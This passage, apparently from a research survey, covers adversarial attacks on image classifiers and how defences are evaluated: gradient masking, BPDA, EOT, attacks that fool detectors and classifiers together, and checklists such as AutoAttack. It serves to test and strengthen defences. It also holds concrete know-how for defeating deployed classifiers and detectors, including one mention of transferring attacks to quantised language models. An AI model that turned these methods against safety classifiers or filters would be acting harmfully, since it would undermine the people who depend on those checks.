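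To hinder label-only attacks, the service has to make the labels themselves unreliable. Suppose a two-class service flips each answer with probability $\nu$. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the direction across the boundary from a sum over its queries. The flips multiply the useful part of that sum by $1 - 2\nu$ and leave the random part about the same, so the attacker can compensate with $1/(1-2\nu)^2$ times as many queries.

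| Share of answers flipped | Clean accuracy | Queries needed for the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 1 × |
| 5% | 87.8% | 1.23 × |
| 10% | 83.6% | 1.56 × |
| 25% | 71.0% | 4 × |

So honest customers lose far more than the attacker. The calculation leaves out the binary search for the boundary, the part of HopSkipJumpAttack that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced in PopSkipJump. PopSkipJump keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary, instead of discarding half of the line after each answer. It updates these probabilities with each answer and sends the next query where the answer is expected to give the most information. It also increases the number of test directions to suit the noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried it on existing randomised defences and concluded that these add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

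Adding noise to the picture before classifying it harms honest customers less, because it mostly changes the labels of pictures near a decision boundary. But it also saves the attacker some work. Ilyas and colleagues had to add noise to their own queries to turn labels into a substitute for scores. When the service adds the noise, the attacker only has to repeat a query.

A service could instead randomise its answers only to queries that a stateful defence has flagged, and answer all others exactly. The attacker would then no longer see a clear rejection. Feng and colleagues think an attacker could still recognise random answers by their distribution. They also point out that if someone sends the same picture twice and the second answer is random, the service may mislabel an unaltered picture.

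### Should the defence change during an attack?

OARS works because the attacker adapts to a defence that stays the same. One response is to make the defence adapt too, since the service sees every query and can learn from them. It could change its thresholds, vary the delay before a ban, or retrain its encoder on the queries that got through. Chen and colleagues suggested training the encoder and the blinding network against each other, so that each learns from the other's successes.

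Changing the threshold alone would achieve little. In Feng and colleagues' image tests, finding the right noise width usually took ten rounds of 20 queries. If a service changed its threshold once a day, the attacker would therefore need about 200 extra queries a day, which would cost $0.30 at $1.50 per thousand. More frequent changes would cost the attacker more, but even the strictest setting would have to keep false alarms at a level honest customers accept, so the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe would still apply. Lee and colleagues use secret random numbers when they compare pictures, which makes the exact limit harder to find, but their detection rule stays fixed during an attack, as do the rules of the other defences in the table.

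## Why did defences published in 2017 and 2018 appear to work?

Most of these defences appeared to work because their authors tested them with attacks that ignored the defence or followed gradients the defence had made useless. Two studies showed this by attacking the published defences again. The 2017 study examined methods for detecting adversarial examples, and the 2018 study mostly examined defences meant to classify them correctly.

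### Ten detectors

By 2017, many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers turned to recognising and rejecting them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Each relied on some property that seemed to set adversarial examples apart from ordinary pictures:

- Three trained a neural network to tell them apart, using the pixels or values inside the classifier.
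- Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites a picture as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset.
- Two used statistical tests to check whether inputs came from the same distribution as ordinary pictures.
- Two blurred the picture or switched off random units in the network, on the assumption that adversarial examples would not keep their wrong labels.

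Carlini and Wagner tested the methods against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender built the detector but lacks the trained detector and its exact training data, so it attacks a substitute.

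Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, which any useful detector should stop. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10 but 81% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. A statistical test could not tell 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures from ordinary ones. Another method scored how typical a picture was of its class, and it rated the adversarial CIFAR-10 picture as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

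These detectors had picked up traits of particular attacks or datasets. One of the PCA methods relied on adversarial MNIST digits having far larger values in the last principal components than ordinary digits. This difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in MNIST because each digit sits in the middle of a larger black frame. A typical attack adds faint noise there. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border alone, and on CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary pictures, though their tests do not rule out that such a property exists.

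### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

A perfect-knowledge attacker needs an objective that covers both the classifier and the detector. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F$, and the detector's output $Z_D$ is positive when it rejects a picture. Carlini and Wagner added one more class for rejected pictures and gave it the logit

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_i Z_F(x)_i.$$

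If the classifier's largest logit is 2 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 3, which is the highest, so it is the predicted class. If the detector's output is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 1 and is not predicted. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can then treat the classifier and detector as a single classifier, and any picture classified as the target class has also passed the detector.

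Attacks of this kind defeated all ten detectors, using a loss suited to each. The table shows how much further the average adversarial example had to be from the original to evade some of them.

| Method | Dataset | L2 distance without it | L2 distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
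| Score for how typical a picture is | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Switching off random units | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Switching off random units | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well. A transfer attack on the extra-class method succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for a classifier without the defence.

The detector that switches off random units held up best. It runs the network many times with different units off and rejects the picture if the outputs vary too much. It caught 60% of the pictures made with the combined objective. Carlini and Wagner then drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different units off, and added up the attack's loss over all of them. Because a picture that fools every version gives stable outputs, this attack succeeded 98% of the time. Stopping after the first attempt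 would have made the defence look fairly strong. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and thought randomness the most promising direction for future work.

A defence can also look good when it is compared with a weak baseline. One defence used PCA to keep only the first 25 components of each image, which made a simple network nearly three times as hard to fool. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and more accurate.

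### How a model can hide its gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term gradient masking in 2016. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples built on a smoothed version of the classifier still fool the original.

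A network can also learn to mask its gradients. In adversarial training, the defender trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Early versions built these examples with a single gradient step to save time. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a network can do well in such training either by learning to resist all small changes or by bending its loss sharply around each training picture so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. The second method weakens the attack without making the network more robust.

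They examined an Inception-v3 network trained like this. Its gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary Inception-v3, so they had not vanished. But the change found by one gradient step now pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the change found by many steps, as the average cosine between them had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02.

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking caused by the defence's design. They distinguish three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and exploding or vanishing gradients) and give a remedy for each.

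### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some part of the defence has no useful derivative. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) proposed several defences of this kind, which change a picture before the classifier sees it. The simplest were JPEG compression and rounding every colour value to one of eight levels. The strongest were total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills in the gaps as smoothly as possible, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean ones. Guo and colleagues thought the main strength of these two methods was that they are random and lack derivatives. But in their main tests, the attacker did not know about the transformation.

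The two-pixel picture from earlier shows why rounding fails. Both pixels start at 0.5. Raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount $r$ reduces the cat's lead over the dog to $1 - 7r$, so the label changes at $r = 0.143$.

Suppose the service now rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Any change smaller than 0.05 disappears, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stays where it started. But once $r$ passes 0.15, the pixels round to 0.7 and 0.3, and the lead is $1 - 7 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. Rounding has moved the decision boundary only from 0.143 to 0.15. If the cat's lead had started at 1.1, rounding would have moved the boundary closer, from 0.157 to 0.15.

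A label-only attack does not need the missing gradient. It can start at $r = 0.5$, where one pixel is white, the other is black and the label is "dog". Binary search then tests 0.25, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.156, and the classifier returns "dog", "cat", "dog" and "dog". After these four queries, the attacker has an adversarial example at 0.156.

With full access to the model, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it uses a similar function that has a useful derivative. If $g$ is the preprocessor and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x)$ is usually close to $x$, and the simplest stand-in is a function that leaves the picture unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so

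$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker rounds the current picture $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture, and applies the step to the unrounded one. In the example, the attacker uses this gradient to raise the first pixel and lower the second. With steps of 0.06 and a budget of 0.16, each pixel's total shift is 0.06, then 0.12, then 0.16. After each of the first two steps, the rounded pixels have shifted by 0.1 and "cat" still leads by 0.3. After the third, they have shifted by 0.2 and the label is "dog".

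The same method works for any layer inside a network, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles the layer. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. If the attacker uses the smooth function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack becomes much weaker or useless, because it then targets a different model.

Rounding protects a classifier when natural pixel values are far from the rounding cut-off. This helped the MNIST classifier that Chen and colleagues attacked, which rounded each pixel to black or white at a cut-off of 0.5. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so an attacker has to change such a pixel by at least 0.4 to alter its rounded value. Rounding gives less protection on ordinary photographs, because their pixel values don't cluster at the two extremes.

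Language models that run on phones and other small devices are also often rounded to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the vanishing gradients of such models give a false sense of security, because an attacker can build the attack on the full-precision model and transfer it to the rounded one.

### Stochastic gradients

If a defence makes random choices for every input, the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. A step that helps against one random choice may do nothing against the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the random choices. If the defence applies a transformation $t$ drawn from a set $T$, the attacker uses

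$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Averaging a few noisy gradients gives a usable one. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the right sign 63% of the time, and the average of ten has the right sign 85% of the time.

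Ten samples per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units but favours keeping the most active ones. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Another defence resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. This allows about 12,500 combinations, and its designers thought an attack on many of them computationally impossible. They tested an attack on a small fixed set, which left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

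They combined EOT with BPDA for the transformations that are both random and non-differentiable, such as image quilting. Label-only attacks can also cope with randomness. Chen and colleagues tried HopSkipJumpAttack on a defence that classifies many random points around a picture and takes a majority vote. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 82% of pictures within an L∞ distance of 0.3 after 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as BPDA with full access to the model.

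### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long loop before classifying a picture. Each round of the loop multiplies the gradient as it passes back through. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

Defense-GAN is a defence of this kind that uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. Given an input, Defense-GAN searches for the $z$ whose picture is closest to it and classifies that picture instead. The hope is that the generator cannot produce adversarial examples.

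To avoid the loop, the attacker can change the variable. Let $g$ be the loop, and write the picture as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the loop leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z), \quad \text{and so} \quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the loop, so its gradient is usable. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator, and the attacker minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

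where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to a wrong label. This is the Carlini-Wagner objective with $z$ in place of the pixels. It always found an adversarial example, with changes on average 1.46 times as large as on the undefended classifier.

That result holds only for a version of Defense-GAN with a perfect search. The real search is imprecise and moves many of these pictures to slightly different ones that the classifier gets right. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which left 55% accuracy. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) broke the defence fully in a July 2019 revision. Its attack searched among the generator's pictures while averaging over small random noise, to find ones that would still fool the classifier after slight shifts. This left 3% accuracy within the same budget.

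More recent defences clean pictures with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, one of these defences, shows that BPDA can also be too weak a test. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 81.40% under BPDA with EOT, while *TARO* (2026) lists it as 51.25% under projected gradient descent with EOT. The settings differed, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the standard AutoAttack tests also overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, so researchers now compute the full gradient through all the steps with a memory-saving technique. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the apparent strength of these defences partly to inaccurate gradients and partly to tests that clean each adversarial example only once.

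### Nine defences from one conference

Nine of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks, which used the three remedies, broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

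| Method | How it works | Dataset | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects unusual distances to neighbouring pictures | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
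| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the picture with a generated one | MNIST | 96% | 55% |

The L∞ budget was 0.031 for all methods except the input transformations and Defense-GAN, which had L2 budgets. The figures are for each method alone. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept 47% by itself, so adding the encoding had made it worse. The combined network had trained on examples from a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. The ninth method, a variant of adversarial training,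 kept 15% at half the budget, close to the reported figure.

Researchers proposed one of the seven methods, local intrinsic dimensionality, as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defence, though they also reported that an attack aimed at it had failed. Athalye and colleagues built high-confidence adversarial examples without considering the detector based on this property, and it accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of ordinary pictures. Like the properties in the 2017 study, this one may have been a by-product of the attacks the original researchers had used.

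### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked its own defence for all five on CIFAR-10 and found none. The last column gives its results.

| Warning sign | Accuracy of a defence without the sign |
|---|---|
| A single gradient step works better than many steps | 76.81% after one step, 44.83% after 40 |
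| A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack | 70.13% under transfer, 44.83% under direct attack |
| An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures | 0% with a very large budget |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | none found in 100,000 samples |
| A larger budget does not make the attack more successful | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as the budget doubles from 8/255 to 64/255 |

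Defense-GAN's original tests showed the third sign. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so every attack should succeed. In these tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack had no such limit but changed the label at most 30% of the time.

The clearest sign that a defence only appears to work is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. Someone with the model's weights can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best black-box attack. If the white-box attack in a test does worse, the gradients it followed were misleading, and the black-box attack has found adversarial examples that it missed.

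Thermometer encoding showed a sign of gradient masking before anyone broke it, because examples built on another network fooled it more often than a direct attack did. With adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack in its own paper, but only 67% against examples from another network. An Inception-v3 network trained on single-step examples misclassified 26.6% of pictures when Tramèr and colleagues took a single step using its own gradient, and 36.3% when they used the gradient of an undefended Inception-v4. The 2016 paper that named gradient masking reported the same pattern on MNIST. When a network was trained on changes of 0.15, a direct attack with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 10% of pictures and a substitute-based attack on 39%. When the training used changes of 0.3, both rates were below 1.5%.

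The absence of this sign proves much less, because the black-box attack may be weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares projected gradient descent with an attack that estimates gradients from scores, and finds masking in only one type of model. But most of its estimates use 16 samples for 784-pixel images, which gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that its object detector has no obfuscated gradients because transfer attacks did worse than white-box attacks, but it did not try attacks that query the detector.

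Another check compares the gradient with finite differences. *DRIFT* (2025) moves a picture a short way in random directions and tests whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts. The predictions were accurate for its own defence, which rules out missing or wrong gradients. However, its longest step was an L2 distance of 0.01, while an attacker with the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 can move a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about 6. A loss that bends sharply just beyond the tested range, as in the Inception-v3 network, could pass this check and still mislead an attack.

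## What must a sound evaluation of a defence contain?

A sound evaluation specifies which attacker the defence is supposed to stop, uses attacks designed to beat it, and gives evidence that those attacks were working properly. Most of today's standards come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019. Its authors included designers of defences, such as Papernot and Mądry, and people who had broken them, such as Athalye and Carlini.

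Robustness is harder to measure than clean accuracy because it depends on the worst case. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. The defender has to show that no attack works, and usually the only way is to try hard to break the defence and fail.

### A claim that others can test

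An evaluation starts with a threat model. Without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for instance by replacing the whole picture. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If the claim is that a defence resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger L2 change does not refute it, even if that change is tiny by some other measure.

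The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from an 1883 work on ciphers and holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

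Random choices made anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to a network's output does not, because an attacker who knows the network can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A stateful defence's rejection threshold also fails, because the OARS attack infers it from the rejections.

### Attacks that could succeed

Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Such a paper should identify the attacks that could defeat the defence and show that each one fails. Testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is the bare minimum, and they advise against citing Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors to justify stopping there.

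The checklist also recommends at least one attack that uses only the model's scores and one that uses only its labels. Both should succeed less often than a white-box attack, and if they don't, the defence is probably masking its gradients. However, randomisation also made the gradient-free attacks of 2019 fail, so their failure against a randomised model is weak evidence that the model is robust.

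An attack can also fail because it stopped too early. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a defence that combined several networks and had been tested with only ten steps of projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy was 48% in the original test and 0% after 100 steps. Limiting the attacker to few steps is rarely realistic, since almost anyone who can compute 100 steps can compute 1,000.

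A sound evaluation should also include a plot of accuracy against perturbation size, up to sizes at which every attack ought to succeed. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy at that budget is still above chance, the attack is faulty.

Finally, a defence's authors should release their code and the trained model they tested, because a paper rarely describes every detail. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 conference defences as evaluating them.

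### Combining attacks picture by picture

Different attacks may fool a classifier on different pictures. Suppose one attack works on the first 50 of 100 test pictures and another on the last 50. The best single attack then gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every picture, so the true figure is 0%.

Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about picture $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. The figure to report is

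$$\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; \min_a\, c_a(x), \quad \text{not} \quad \min_a\; \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; c_a(x).$$

Using several attacks together usually lowers accuracy only slightly more than using the best one alone. For many of the defences that Croce and Hein tested, the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 defence, however, the best of four attacks left 29.10% accuracy and all four together left 26.93%, which is 217 more errors in 10,000 pictures.

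### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein found that even authors who tried to follow the checklist could get their evaluations wrong. They designed AutoAttack to work without any tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and combines the results picture by picture:

- **Auto-PGD with the usual training loss.** This version of projected gradient descent starts with large steps. It halves them when progress slows, then continues from the best point found so far.
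- **Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits.** The search is the same but uses a different loss, and it aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also with nine target classes.
- **The Square Attack.** This is the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries per picture.

The basic form of the logit ratio is

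$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, it equals −0.5. If the logits are 200, 100 and 0, it is still −0.5, so the scaling that made defensive distillation look strong has no effect. On a distilled network, Pintor and colleagues measured 99% robust accuracy using Auto-PGD with the training loss and 0% using the ratio.

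AutoAttack includes a black-box search because its other three attacks follow gradients, and a single defence can mislead all three. For example, k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the loss jump erratically. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, while FAB left it at the clean accuracy of 79.28%. The Square Attack, which is the black-box search, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

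Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that did not use randomness. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. This shows that a fixed set of attacks can catch many common mistakes, such as a badly chosen step size or loss.

A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. Croce and Hein present their set, AutoAttack, as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. Pintor and colleagues tested a model protected by JPEG compression and another layer that hides gradients. Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, could not attack the model directly, so the researchers built the adversarial examples on an undefended copy. The model's accuracy on these examples was still 51% or 70%, depending on the attack's loss function. An attack that approximated the missing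 gradients reduced accuracy to 1%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences and listed each model's AutoAttack result beside its best known robust accuracy, so a stronger attack found later can correct an entry. RobustBench also flags an entry as suspect if the black-box Square Attack succeeds more often than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed results, because a black-box search may also fail.

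### Testing the attack

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. Pintor and colleagues describe six ways in which gradient attacks fail, and give a measurable sign and a remedy for each.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or causes an error | approximate the faulty part (BPDA) |
| Erratic gradient | the loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the picture | average over many points (EOT) |
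| Faulty attack code | the search found an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | return the best point |
| Search stopped too early | the best loss was still improving in the last ten steps | use more steps or change the step size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | the example fools a simplified copy but not the real model | include the whole defence in the attack |
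| Search gets stuck | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | use a different loss |

The third fault was present in the projected gradient descent code of four widely used software libraries. An evaluation that shows none of the six signs does not prove that a model is robust, because the attack may have some other fault. A sign also doesn't show how wrong a result is. Pintor and colleagues found the last sign in tests of six recently published robust models and called those evaluations unreliable, but did not show how much lower the true accuracy was.

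Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test, which plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. For each test picture, it works as follows:

1. Draw random points around the picture, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to put the picture and the inner points in one class and the outer points in another.
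3. Run the original attack on this new classifier.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also run a random search. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

They applied the test to 13 published defences that later attacks, including two of their own, had shown to be much weaker than reported. The original evaluations of 11 of these defences failed the test. One of the defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With that fault fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every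 planted example and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

One of the two flawed evaluations that passed the planted test had misapplied a sound attack. The attack moved each picture away from the label the classifier gave it rather than away from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this error because its new classifier always labels the original picture correctly. The test also needs changes for networks without an ordinary last layer, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

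AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares attack implementations with one another. For each model, it combines the smallest changes found by any attack into a best known result. It then plots robust accuracy against perturbation size for each attack and measures the area $A$ under the curve. The attack's score is

$$\frac{B - A_{\text{attack}}}{B - A_{\text{best}}},$$

where $B$ is the clean accuracy multiplied by the perturbation size at which the best known result reaches 0% accuracy. If $B$ is 0.09 and the areas are 0.05 for the attack and 0.04 for the best known result, the attack scores 80%. No attack reached 100% on average across the models, which is another reason to combine several.

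The same attack can score very differently depending on who wrote the code. With an L1 budget on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version used up the limit of 2,000 passes through the model because it restarted its search five times, and it might do much better with a higher limit. With an L2 budget on ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2%, while another library's version, which used the logit ratio as its loss, scored 95.9%.

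### Should white-box defences avoid randomness?

The checklist allows a defence to keep fresh randomness secret from the attacker, but *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible.

An attacker can send the same picture to a randomised classifier more than once. If the classifier has a 90% chance of labelling any given picture correctly each time, independently of its earlier answers, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the defender instead fixes the random choices once, about 90% of pictures get the right label, and repeating a query never changes the answer.

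Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of three random defences and attacked both versions of each with projected gradient descent. For randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, the two versions were equally robust with as few as five copies. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise to a picture and then moves it towards more probable pictures.

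The third defence, DiffPure, fits the argument less well. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern, although alternating between three patterns restored the 88%. Since later attacks left DiffPure with much lower accuracy, the noise may have hindered this attack more than it protected the model.

Randomised defences are harder to evaluate. Black-box attacks work less well on them, evaluators can't easily check whether the loss is smooth, and each kind of randomness may need its own attack. If a defence isn't random, evaluators can also search a small slice of the space around an image exhaustively and compare the result with a gradient attack on the same slice. On k-winners-take-all, the exhaustive search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of projected gradient descent found 63%. On an undefended network, they found 98% and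 92%.

Randomness can still be useful in a defence. The mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing fails if the noise is fixed. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness can hinder black-box attackers, so a service that keeps its weights secret may still have reason to use it. They recommend that anyone who publishes a random defence also evaluate a fixed version, which lets others check the claim while the service keeps using randomness.

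### Objections to the standards

Meeting these standards takes a lot of work. The checklist has 25 main items, many with several parts, and Pintor and colleagues say that researchers have mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They think a useless defence could satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

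If authors do less to test their own defences, others have to do more, and few people do. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated defences for every ten that proposed them. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A critic can reject a proof by pointing out a faulty step, without proving the theorem false. Similarly, they argue, if an attack fails the planted-example test, that should be enough to reject the evaluation, even if nobody has yet broken the defence. This seems fair, because authors can run the test themselves before publishing.

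A small distance budget also covers only some of the changes a real attacker could make. For defences that claim to be robust in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest also testing rotations, shifts, common kinds of image damage and random noise. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. That result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, since a large enough change defeats any classifier. Still, a high score under one measure of distance is no evidence of robustness under another.

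The US standards agency NIST also sees evaluation as a weak point. Its taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), finalises guidelines that NIST first published in 2024 and described then as voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST wants designers to test new defences against attacks they did not foresee. NIST acknowledges that evaluations are less rigorous because such testing is difficult and slow, and it calls for standardised benchmarks.

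Laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, may make the quality of these tests more important. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a weak attack could be invalid, and advise anyone testing a model to check the attack code first.

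## Why did defences tested against adaptive attacks still fail?

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack proves little if the attack is badly designed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences without needing new techniques, though most of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Later image defences have failed for similar reasons, in one case because of a single line of code.

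### Thirteen defences from three conferences

All thirteen had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose each one to illustrate a different idea, and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as another on the list. They did not drop any defence after seeing the results. The sample shows that the problem was not limited to one kind of defence, though it can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail.

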